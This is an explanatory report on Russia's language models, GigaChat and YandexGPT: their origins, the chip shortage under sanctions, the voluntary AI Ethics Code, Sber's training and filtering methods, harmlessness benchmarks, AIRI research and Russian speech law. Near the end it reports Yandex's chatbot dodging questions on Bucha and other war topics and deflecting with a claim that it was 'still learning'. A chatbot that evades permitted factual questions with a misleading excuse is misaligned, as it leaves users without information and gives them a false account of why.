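# Russia's Language Models and Their Safety Claims: GigaChat, YandexGPT and AIRI

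## Who builds Russia's language models, and with what hardware?

GigaChat and YandexGPT are Russia's two best-known families of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue or respond to text. Sber, the country's largest bank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, the search company, makes YandexGPT, which most people use through Yandex's assistant, Alice. T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries also have models.

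Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pre-training, they train the network on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers show it good answers and train it to prefer some answers over others. Pre-training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months, while a firm with a few dozen chips can post-train a model that another company has published. Much of the argument over how Russian the Russian models are is about whether their developers did the pre-training themselves or only post-trained someone else's model.

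### The companies and the institute

The Russian state controls Sber, whose chief executive, German Gref, suggested as early as 2016 that the digital economy could be an alternative to dependence on oil and gas. The economist Kiselev, who helped organise Sber's technology panel at the St Petersburg forum that year, recalls the remark with some bitterness in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026). He now regards GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. In January 2026, Sber acquired 41.9% of Element, Russia's biggest chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware.

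Yandex is Russia's largest internet company, with revenue of 386 billion roubles ($4.89 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Yandex reports 16% increase in Q2 revenue* (2026). It had a Dutch parent until July 2024, when the two split after almost two years of negotiations, according to Marrow's *Who is Arkady Volozh, former Yandex CEO*. Most of the businesses that earn money stayed in Russia, and the founder, Arkady Volozh, returned to lead Nebius, a new AI group based in Amsterdam. Nebius, which has free access to the newest chips, unlike the Russian business, has since signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

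AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow, is Sber's own institute and supplies underlying technology for the bank's models, according to 心智观察所's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russian AI. AIRI also researches model safety. Sber and Yandex compete, but both belong to the AI Alliance, a Russian industry association. At a joint stand in 2026, the alliance exhibited language models from Sber, Yandex and T-Bank, along with AIRI's systems for 3D modelling from text.

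### From the first GigaChat to GigaChat 4

Yandex published YaLM-100B, a research model with 100 billion parameters, in June 2022, before the ChatGPT boom. *YandexGPT (language model)*, from systems-analysis.ru, describes it as the forerunner of Yandex's commercial models. Sber released a chatbot before Yandex did, opening GigaChat to invited testers on 24 April 2023. The bank claimed that GigaChat conversed more intelligently in Russian than foreign neural networks did, Marrow reported in *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat*.

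Yandex followed on 17 May 2023 by building YandexGPT into Alice. Yandex said it used its own supercomputers to train the network, first on books, articles and websites that its search technology had selected from billions of documents, then on hundreds of thousands of well-written sample answers. This first version did not use Alice's earlier replies in a conversation.

Yandex released YandexGPT 2 in September 2023 and YandexGPT 4 in October 2024. YandexGPT 4 could handle about 60 pages of text and came in a Pro version and a lighter Lite version. In spring 2025 Yandex completed YandexGPT 5 Lite, an open model available to developers in pre-trained and post-trained versions. The licence limits the post-trained version to 10 million output tokens a month, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). Yandex released YandexGPT 5.1 Pro for business customers at the end of August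 2025. In Yandex's own blind comparisons, the model narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1, winning 56% of cases, according to a post on Astana Hub.

In 2026 Yandex began replacing the name YandexGPT with Alice AI. In September it released a new model called Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion active parameters according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026).

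Sber's current model in March 2025 was GigaChat 2. The bank later previewed GigaChat Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, and moved to GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026. On 26 November 2026 it presented GigaChat 4 and a smaller model, GigaChat 4 37B, at AI Journey, its annual conference in Moscow. GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at each step. Sber released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), Sber says the model can plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct its mistakes, working for several hours if necessary. Sber presented this as catching up with the leading foreign models, which it acknowledged could already work this way.

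### What a mixture of experts saves

One of the main ways Russian developers get more out of the chips they have is by building models that use only some of their parameters for each token. In an ordinary, "dense" network, every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router, itself a small network, picks a few of them for each token. Only the chosen experts run, so the model has fewer active parameters than total parameters.

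Sber's open model GigaChat-A3B makes a convenient example, since its developers set out the design in *GigaChat Family* (2025). It has 28 layers. All but the first contain 64 experts for the router to choose from, plus two shared experts that process every token. If *x* is the list of numbers that stands for the token at this point, the output of such a layer is, in outline,

*y* = *S*₁(*x*) + *S*₂(*x*) + Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*)

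*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the shared experts, and the sum includes only the few experts *E*ᵢ that the router picks, each with a weight *g*ᵢ. The model has 20 billion parameters and uses about 3.3 billion of them per token. In the developers' tests, it trained twice as fast as dense models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and produced answers with 40% less delay.

The model was pre-trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, this took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia's existing supercomputers contain, could do that in two and a half weeks at 40% of their peak speed. A dense 20-billion-parameter network would take six times as long.

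This design saves computation but not memory, because the router may choose any expert for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, GigaChat 4 takes up 708 gigabytes, which would fill nine of the largest A100 cards before it processes any text. Sber tried to reduce this with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. Mitchell (2026), in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*, reported that it was nearly half the size of the earlier Ultra and wrote long texts up to four times faster. The speed came partly from linear attention. Ordinary attention relates each new word to the preceding text by going back over all of it, while linear attention carries forward a condensed record. Anton Frolov, who heads the work at Sber, saw the result as proof that a strong model is possible "with fundamentally fewer resources". Less than five months later, GigaChat 4 returned to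 the size of the first Ultra preview.

### How Russian are they?

Sber's developers call GigaChat the first family of models designed and pre-trained from scratch for the Russian language. "From scratch" means that they began with an untrained network instead of someone else's finished one. "For the Russian language" is harder to accept. Web pages supplied 4.4 trillion of the roughly 5.3 trillion distinct tokens in the training data, and about 64% of that web text was English and 26% Russian. In Sber's defence, that 26% is still more than a trillion tokens. The specifically Russian parts are the post-training and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which the team selected from more than a hundred candidates with Russian as its first concern. The same developers complain that YandexGPT and MTS's model Cotype are "not fully pre-trained on Russian texts", but by their own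 figures neither is GigaChat. They may have meant that their rivals had started from a foreign model, though they did not write that.

Gref was blunter in July 2026. According to Respublica's *Censored AI*, a polemic against Yandex, he said publicly that YandexGPT 5 was a fine-tuned version of Qwen, the open model of the Chinese company Alibaba. Коммерсантъ's *«Яндекс» ответил на слова Грефа о зависимости компании от китайского ИИ* (2026), a news report from 17 July and the more reliable source, gives a broader and vaguer accusation, that Yandex depended on Chinese AI and had given up developing its own models. Yandex denied this, saying that it was developing its own foundation models and did not depend on outside solutions. The denial does not fully answer the narrower accusation, because a company can develop its own models and still start one product from Alibaba's parameters.

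Five days later the AI Alliance published comments by Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy at the bank, praising Yandex's open-source work, including YandexGPT 5 Lite.

Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that those of Yandex, T-Bank, MTS and Wildberries are all built on Qwen, and that only GigaChat is not, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. This is the most specific evidence that Yandex built on another developer's model, though testing a finished chatbot is a weaker guide to its origin than comparing the parameters themselves. *Yandex Submission to the WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*, by Yandex engineers (Karpachev, Enikeeva et al., 2025), calls YandexGPT "an in-house general-purpose LLM", but that phrase could also describe a model that Yandex developed from someone else's.

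The claim of independence does not hold for the industry as a whole. The AI Alliance maintains that its members have built their models "from the very beginning" as a sovereign stack that needs no external suppliers. But Sber's developers list a model from T-Bank, an Alliance member, among the Russian adaptations of Qwen and similar foreign models.

Sber's published scores show the appeal of building on a borrowed base model. On HumanEval, a programming test, the version of Qwen 2.5 that Sber chose for comparison solved 85% of the problems, while the better of the two GigaChat-A3B models solved 38%. Qwen also led by 63% to 60% on the Russian edition of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GigaChat was well ahead on RuBQ, a set of Russian factual questions, with 69% against Qwen's 37%. A company that has few chips and wants a model that programs well will do better to start from Qwen and add the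 Russian knowledge afterwards.

On 21 September 2026, two months after the quarrel, Yandex openly released the pre-trained version of Alice AI Foundation LLM and stressed that it had trained the model entirely from scratch, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). In Ведомости's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026), Sber commented that the model was compact. The open parameters let outsiders compare the model with Qwen directly, which Yandex's denial in July did not, but they prove nothing about YandexGPT 5.

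Who builds a model now matters legally, because the AI law of July 2026 creates special statuses for "sovereign" and "national" models. Customers seem to care less about this. On Yandex's cloud platform for businesses, Yandex's models accounted for only 54% of the tokens processed in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen had 21.2%, the Chinese DeepSeek 13.5% and an open model from OpenAI 7.5%.

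### Sanctions and the chip shortage

Developers train LLMs on graphics processors (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States banned the sale of semiconductors and other high technology to Russia. The ban also covers certain foreign goods made with American equipment, software or blueprints, so Russian buyers can't lawfully avoid it by buying those goods from a third country. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan imposed similar bans, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had been assembling some of the leading Russian-designed chips, stopped deliveries. Renting computing power also became difficult because Amazon, Microsoft and Google had paused cloud sales to new Russian customers by March 2022 (Fortune, 2022). On 6 April the US Treasury put full blocking sanctions on Sberbank. The export ban limits access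 to computing power more than sanctions on individual companies do, because it applies to every buyer in Russia, including Yandex. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies published in October 2026, found that most of them were not under sanctions and that the industry still depended on imported chips.

The Wall Street Journal used United Nations trade data to estimate the effect in a December 2025 article that To Vima republished. Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied about 22% of these goods in 2021 and 92% in 2024. The true fall in imports is probably smaller because trade statistics omit smuggled chips, but people in the trade describe the same scarcity. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the newspaper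 that chips are available through China or Central Asia, but that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

Mironenko writes in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that Russian companies took LLMs seriously only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, when the war in Ukraine had already made hardware hard to get. None had stocked up beforehand. GPUs that cost $30,000 to $40,000 elsewhere cost more in Russia because they arrive by indirect routes.

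Yandex and Sber still rely mostly on five supercomputers that predate the main sanctions. Yandex runs Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, and Sber runs Christofari and Christofari Neo. These machines mainly use Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, released in 2020 and 2017 respectively. In 2023 Yandex could still call its machines the most powerful of their kind in Russia and Eastern Europe. By August 2026 Chervonenkis, the strongest of them, had dropped out of the top 100 in the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers.

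At Sber's GigaConf conference in September 2026, Gref said Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and warned that the gap might persist, according to Life.ru's *Греф* (2026). He blamed the lack of computing power, as Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reports. Days later Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, agreed with Gref that developing AI in Russia was very hard in present conditions, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

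The lag may be longer than half a year. That figure roughly fits Sber's account of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which in July 2026 came close on several measures to DeepSeek 3.2, released the previous December. But Sber ran those tests internally and published no full table of results. In late 2025, users ranked the best Russian model only 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts the lag at three to five years, which Russia tries to narrow with smuggled hardware.

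Kiselev doubts that chips are the root of the problem. In his view, Russia has weak property rights and no independent courts, and such countries fail to turn good science into good business whether or not they can import processors. Emigration is another problem that more GPUs would not fix. Russian officials have acknowledged that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not come back, and one of Mironenko's sources knew of senior people from Yandex's LLM team who had gone abroad, some to OpenAI. Still, pre-training is the one stage where skill can make up for a lack of hardware only up to a point, and Gref, who has the money to buy chips, has tried to find them.

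At the start of 2025 President Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research, and in May 2026 Gref travelled there to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese-made chips. The talks were inconclusive, a person with knowledge of them told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia*, 2026). An analyst at the Brookings Institution had foreseen the difficulty in March 2022, when he told Fortune that the Russians "have nowhere to go, and the Chinese know that".

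Foreign data centres are another possibility. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets companies use centres abroad if the security services permit it. Kazakhstan is the obvious candidate. At AI Journey in November, its president told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. A month earlier, the Kazakh group Freedom Holding had announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest B300 chips. It is unclear whether Russian firms could use those servers, because Freedom's head has cut his business links with Russia. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said whether it will move anything abroad.

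Domestic production is much further off. Under the 2022 plan, Russia was to make 28-nanometre chips in 2027 and 14-nanometre chips in 2030 (the smaller the figure, the more circuitry fits on a chip). In *俄罗斯手搓芯片，真相很悲壮*, the Chinese journalist 荣 (2026) compares this plan with the programme that the United Microelectronics Company, a new state holding, announced on 5 October 2026. The budget has shrunk from 3.19 trillion roubles to 1.1 trillion, with Sber among the institutions due to share the cost, and the 14-nanometre factory is now due in 2036. Its chips would still be less dense than the 7-nanometre A100s already in Russia's supercomputers.

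## What have the developers promised and done about safety?

### The AI Ethics Code

Sber and Yandex signed the AI Ethics Code, a form of self-regulation, on 26 October 2021, eighteen months before GigaChat appeared. The other members of the AI Alliance and companies such as Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, also signed. According to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*, President Putin had called for a code in December 2020, and the Alliance wrote it with the Economic Development Ministry and the government's Analytical Center.

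AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, a presentation for prospective signatories, summarizes the code in six principles. Developers should put people's rights and interests first, acknowledge their responsibility when they create and use AI, and accept that humans always answer for the consequences. They should use AI where it benefits people, put the development of the technology above competition, and be as open as possible about its capabilities and risks. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), a legal summary, adds that developers should not leave moral choices to AI systems, and that any decision on AI that significantly affects society should come with a scientific forecast of the risks. Openness is the easiest principle for outsiders to check, because anyone can read what a company has published about its models' risks.

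The Code is voluntary and non-binding. It covers only civilian AI, not military systems. Signatories appoint AI ethics officers and may set up their own ethics commissions. A central commission sits above these. AI Alliance Russia lists 23 members of the central commission on the Code's website. Its chairman is Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, and Yandex's Alexander Krainov is a member. Both men were also on the first commission, which had ten members, according to an earlier version of the site.

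The Code is not legally binding. Anyone can report an unethical use of AI through a form on the website, and the commission promises a reply. A working group assesses whether signatories comply, but neither the website nor the presentation mentions a fine, expulsion or any other penalty. The closest is a collection of "worst practices" that signatories may compile. Neznamov, a manager at the bank that makes GigaChat, also belongs to the working group, so he would help assess a complaint about GigaChat unless he stepped aside.

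The commission has also read the openness principle rather loosely. It says that telling people they are dealing with AI is desirable, but rejects a universal requirement to do so. Yet the Alliance's presentation lists an AI system that taught at a university for six months without the students noticing as an example of an ethical problem.

The number of signatories in September 2024 is given as either 423 or 820. The first figure is the number of organisations that signed at the International Technology Congress that month, and the second is the total after they joined. The figures are easy to confuse because the total before the congress was also about 400. The total on the website has since reached 1,294. An organisation joins by sending in a signed form, which helps explain how the membership could double at a single event.

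### The companies' own principles

Sber's board has adopted its own five AI principles: AI should be secure, explainable, reliable, responsible and fair. Unlike the Code, they are mandatory throughout the Sber group, according to the press release in East-West Digital News' *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*. The first commits Sber to keeping its AI "secure, governable and controllable as much as possible" and not letting risks get out of hand or harm people. A working group within the bank's committee on environmental, social and governance matters applies the principles. When someone inside Sber asks, it works with the Sber group's Risk Committee to examine the risks of a particular use of AI.

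Gref said that Sber still had no answer to several ethical problems and that it would make the principles more specific. The principles do not say when a model is too dangerous to release, or name a test that a model has to pass before release.

Yandex promised less. When it moved Alice to YandexGPT 3 in April 2024, its announcement included two sentences on "Responsible AI". In them, Yandex said its commitment to responsible development ensures that Alice "handles sensitive topics with care" and provides sources. Yandex did not specify there which topics it meant or how Alice would handle them. In the same announcement, it said Alice had 66 million monthly users and could address 95% of queries, up from 60%. It also recommended the paid version as a virtual nanny. Two sentences are very little information about the safety of a product with that many users, some of them children.

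### How Sber trains and filters GigaChat

Sber described its methods more fully in *GigaChat Family* in 2025. Professional trainers check every dialogue that the company uses to teach its models to follow instructions. They pick the best answer from several versions of the model, judging safety, factual accuracy, attention to context and how well the answer follows the instructions. It is unclear how much weight safety gets. The developers broke down the roughly 250,000 training items for one open model by subject: 34% general knowledge, 16% science, 12% text editing, 3% business matters and so on. The categories add up to 100%, and none of them is for safety or for refusing dangerous requests. The developers mention long and "aesthetically pleasing" answers when they discuss what they aligned the models towards.

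For the later version of that model, GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5, Sber added Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Let *p* be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and *p*₀ the probability that it gave before this training began. For each pair, define two log-ratios:

*G* = log [*p*(good answer) / *p*₀(good answer)]

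*B* = log [*p*(bad answer) / *p*₀(bad answer)]

A positive *G* means that the good answer has become more likely, and a negative one that it has become less likely. Ordinary DPO adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log σ(β(*G* − *B*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

and β sets how strongly the gap between the two answers counts.

The weakness of this loss is that it depends only on the gap between *G* and *B*. At the start both are zero, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then takes *G* to −1 and *B* to −3. The good answer is now 37% as likely as it was, and the bad answer is 5% as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.2), or 0.598, which counts as an improvement even though the model has become less likely to give the answer people preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has rated and which may be false or harmful. Sber's developers blamed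 this reliance on the gap for hallucinations (invented facts) and instability.

Their modified loss, as printed, is

−log σ(β₁*G* − β₂*B*) + *G*

The separate weights let them reward a rise in the good answer's probability more than a fall in the bad one's. When both answers open with the same words, those words add equally to *G* and *B* in ordinary DPO and cancel out, so keeping them likely doesn't reduce the loss. Making β₁ larger than β₂ means that keeping the shared words likely does reduce it. But weights alone would not fix the problem in the example. With β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.1, the loss still falls, to 0.644, and β₁ would have to be three times β₂ just to stop it from falling.

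The last term is meant to keep the good answer from becoming less likely, but its sign seems to be wrong. The developers describe it as a negative log-likelihood relative to the reference model, which would be −*G*. With both weights at 0.1, subtracting *G* in the example gives a loss of 1.598, which heavily penalizes making the good answer less likely. Adding *G*, as printed, gives −0.402, which strongly rewards it. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because a model trained on the printed formula would unlearn its good answers, but the released model scored about as well as its predecessor.

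Even with the right sign, DPO makes a model safer only if the preference pairs favor safe answers. Sber has not released the DPO data for its proprietary models, so outsiders can't tell how many of the pairs concern dangerous requests.

Sber's other measure is a filter on the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use GigaChat. The developers describe it in a single sentence, as a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content, and don't say what it blocks. They offer it in response to a list of possible misuses that itself includes censorship and infringing the right to information. Russian content law also gives Sber reasons to filter that have little to do with safety. The filter doesn't prevent misuse of the open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter or retrain it.

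### What the harmlessness score measures

The main safety result that Sber has published for GigaChat comes from MERA, a Russian-language benchmark that Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024), in *MERA*, introduced with 21 tasks. One of the tasks, ruHHH, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These are some of the harmlessness scores that Sber reported in 2025:

| Respondent | Harmless score | Correct answers out of 58 |
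|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.966 | 56 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.948 | 55 |
| Human benchmark | 0.948 | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.931 | 54 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | 0.897 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.862 | 50 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct 1.5 (with DPO) | 0.793 | 46 |
| GigaChat-A3B-instruct | 0.759 | 44 |

The right-hand column is an inference, because Fenogenova and colleagues give only the total number of ruHHH questions, 178. The published scores fit a division into 61 on honesty, 59 on helpfulness and 58 on harmlessness. By that division, GigaChat 2 MAX got one more question right than Claude and one fewer than Mixtral. A 95% confidence interval for 55 correct answers out of 58 runs from about 86% to 98%, which includes every score in the table except those of the two small open models. The scores suggest that GigaChat 2 MAX recognises harmful replies better than Sber's small open models do, but they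 can't be used to rank it against the leading models. The two-question gain from DPO could easily be chance.

ruHHH's format limits what the score shows more than the small number of questions does. Each question gives the model a user's query and two ready-made replies, and the model has to pick the more harmless one. It never has to answer a dangerous request itself, so ruHHH would not detect a model that picks the more harmless reply but still writes out instructions for a poison when a user asks for them.

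The questions are translated from an older English test and adapted to Russian culture, not always carefully. In Fenogenova and colleagues' example for honesty, a user asks who was the third president of the Russian Federation. The reply marked as more honest names Dmitry Medvedev as the second president, but he was the third, as the rejected reply guesses.

The answers are also public, unlike those to MERA's main tasks, so they may end up in training data. The organisers forbid training on the benchmark, and they leave the ethics tasks out of the overall ranking because people disagree about ethical criteria.

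MERA isn't fully independent of GigaChat either. The AI Alliance leads the project, and most of the 2024 paper's authors worked at SaluteDevices, the Sber company where the GigaChat team also works. Alena Fenogenova, the paper's first author, later worked on GigaChat's evaluation. Fenogenova and colleagues argue that cooperation between industry and universities keeps the benchmark impartial. Hidden answers and a reproducibility check support this claim for the main tasks, but the support is weaker for ruHHH, whose answers are public.

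MERA also has a harder test of the same kind, a hate-speech task in which a model has to pick which of two replies is toxic towards a given group, such as women or migrants. The other reply is usually toxic towards someone else. People got 98.5% right in 2024, while the best of the 19 open models that Fenogenova and colleagues tried got 61.9%. Sber's table of MERA results for GigaChat does not include this task.

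### AIRI's research on bias and interpretability

AIRI, Sber's research institute, has published less flattering results about GigaChat. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AIRI and several universities collected 109 historical events in which two of four powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) were at odds. They prepared a neutral description of each event and a version from each side, then asked four models to choose one version, call both wrong or call both equally correct. They asked each question three times.

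GigaChat-Max chose the American version in 64% of its answers about American-Soviet events and 71% of those about American-Chinese ones. This is surprising for a model from a Russian state bank, but English made up most of the web text in the open GigaChat model's training data, and the same may be true of Max. Asking it to be unbiased only reduced the 71% to 67%. When the country behind each version was named, GigaChat chose the American one only 14% of the time and called both equally correct 62% of the time. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, it took China's side every time.

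So GigaChat was much more even-handed when it was told which country held each view, and a test that named the countries would have missed most of its preference. However, the American-Chinese figures are based on only 14 events. Other language models drafted some of the texts before the researchers revised them, so the American version may sometimes have been better written. The four powers also do not include post-Soviet Russia, so the results do not show how GigaChat treats Russian politics today.

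Other AIRI work concerns interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues looked for the parts of a DeepSeek model that take part in reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Here the state was a list of 4,096 numbers, the dictionary held 65,536 features, and about 85 were active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can understand.

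They compared the model's written reasoning with ordinary solutions to the same problems and picked ten words typical of the reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait". They then scored every feature by how strongly it responded around those words. They reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they strengthened one of these features, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is four more of its 30 problems solved. This was the best result among the seven features compared. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best gain was from 93.2% to 95.4%.

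A feature that responds near the word "wait" may be detecting the word rather than reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this by inserting a few telltale words into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model and data, between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features responded. Ma and colleagues wrote counterexamples for the remaining features they examined, and found no feature that reliably tracked reasoning. This does not directly refute the AIRI result, because they chose their features by comparing reasoning with other text, while Galichin and colleagues at AIRI chose theirs by words. But choosing features by words seems, if anything, more open to the objection. Galichin and colleagues partly addressed it by penalising features that responded to only one or two of their ten words.

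*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides more damaging evidence. Five of its six authors had worked on the AIRI study, though the new paper gives their institute as "AXXX". The researchers first tested whether autoencoders could find 3,200 known features in artificial data. In the more realistic of two set-ups, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The researchers then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with weakened ones, in which they had fixed key parts at or near random values. The weakened versions did about as well as the normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be interpreted and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model.

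This undercuts part of the earlier study, in which the researchers cited a reproduction rate of 84% as a sign that their autoencoder was reliable. The improvement on mathematics problems still needs explaining, but it could have occurred even if the features don't mean what their labels suggest. The researchers deserve credit for testing their own tool so severely. However, the interpretability work is weak evidence about Russian models because they did it on DeepSeek, Google and Meta models. Only the bias study examined GigaChat.

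### Dangerous capabilities and outside audits

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give real help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some developers combine these tests with a frontier safety framework, in which they set out in advance which results would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. They may also let outside auditors check the work.

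Sber's developers report no dangerous-capability tests and no outside audit in *GigaChat Family*. The closest test they report is CyberMetric, which measures cybersecurity knowledge and on which GigaChat 2 MAX scored 83%. They present this as an ability and don't discuss whether it would help an attacker, which a knowledge test would measure poorly. They do write in their ethical statement that "thorough evaluations" are crucial for finding vulnerabilities.

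The omission was easier to defend in 2025 than it would be now. The open GigaChat models of that year were small, and their developers admitted that they lacked advanced reasoning. Sber says GigaChat 4 can work on a task for hours. The 2025 paper doesn't cover what Sber tested before releasing GigaChat 4. But this model is also open, so any test for dangerous abilities had to come before the release. Sber can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded, even if it later corrects its own service.

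## What do Russian law and state policy require of the models?

Russian law did not require Sber to test GigaChat 4 for dangerous abilities before publishing it. The law is much stricter about public speech, and a chatbot with tens of millions of users can easily break rules that lawmakers wrote for journalists, bloggers and protesters.

### Speech laws older than the chatbots

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Putin signed two sets of amendments. One made it a crime to publicly spread "knowingly false" information about the armed forces. The other introduced penalties for "discrediting" them, even without saying anything false. Parliament soon extended both to cover state bodies working abroad, and raised the prison terms in March 2023.

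Chatbot operators also have to reckon with the law on extremism, which dates from 2002, and with the ban on "LGBT propaganda", which since December 2022 has covered audiences of any age. In November 2023 the Supreme Court brought these two together by declaring the "international LGBT movement" extremist. The main penalties in the Criminal Code and the Code of Administrative Offences are as follows:

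| Offence | Article | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| False information about the armed forces | Criminal Code, 207.3 | Up to 5 years in prison, or up to 15 if the consequences are grave |
| Discrediting the armed forces, first offence | Administrative Code, 20.3.3 | Usually 300,000–500,000 roubles for a company |
| The same person doing so again within a year | Criminal Code, 280.3 | Up to 5 years in prison |
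| Mass distribution of listed extremist material | Administrative Code, 20.29 | Up to 1 million roubles for a company, or suspension for up to 90 days |
| "LGBT propaganda" | Administrative Code, 6.21 | Up to 5 million roubles for a company |

None of these articles mentions AI, and they are hard to apply to a chatbot. Article 207.3 requires the speaker to know that the information is false, but a language model's developer doesn't know in advance what the model will answer. A reply to one user also may not count as public, at least until the user posts a screenshot. Russian criminal law applies to people, not companies, so a prosecutor who wanted to use Article 207.3 over a chatbot's answer would have to charge an employee or a manager.

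A developer would be unwise to rely on these doubts. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years under the same article, for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. The AI law of July 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because it creates no new offences or sanctions and leaves liability to existing law, according to *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

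### The quarrel over evasive chatbots

A developer can respond to such laws by making its chatbot avoid the subject, but this can also anger officials, as Yandex found in May 2024.

Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of the Security Council, asked Yandex's chatbot when the United States had passed its law on seizing Russian assets and where to find a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. It answered neither question. According to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, it replied that it was still learning and didn't want to look stupid. It gave the distance from Kyiv to the Russian city of Belgorod as 429 kilometres, but did not answer when he repeated the question. The distance between two cities doesn't discredit anyone, so the place names or the earlier conversation probably triggered the block on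 the second answer.

Medvedev wrote that such failures were grounds for regarding Yandex's managers as "foreign agents". The state applies this legal label to its critics, and it brings many restrictions, including a ban on publishing advertising. The Bell noted that he was threatening people who had chosen to stay in Russia after the invasion, only days after Yandex had passed to a group of Russian investors.

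Later that month Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, raised the same complaint at a forum. He was surprised that Alice and Marusia, the assistant of the social network VKontakte, would not answer questions about Bucha or the legal status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. He said ChatGPT did answer them. He had expected harsh Western propaganda from it, but it gave both sides' opinions, though vaguely.

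Yandex's Alexander Krainov replied that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would most likely have got the product banned. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) took this as a hint at criminal prosecution, but in the words it quotes, Krainov mentions only a hypothetical ban. Igor Ashmanov, a member of Fadeyev's council, then objected to the kind of answer that Fadeyev had just praised ChatGPT for giving. He said there was no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it a fake, and that "the child should have one answer."

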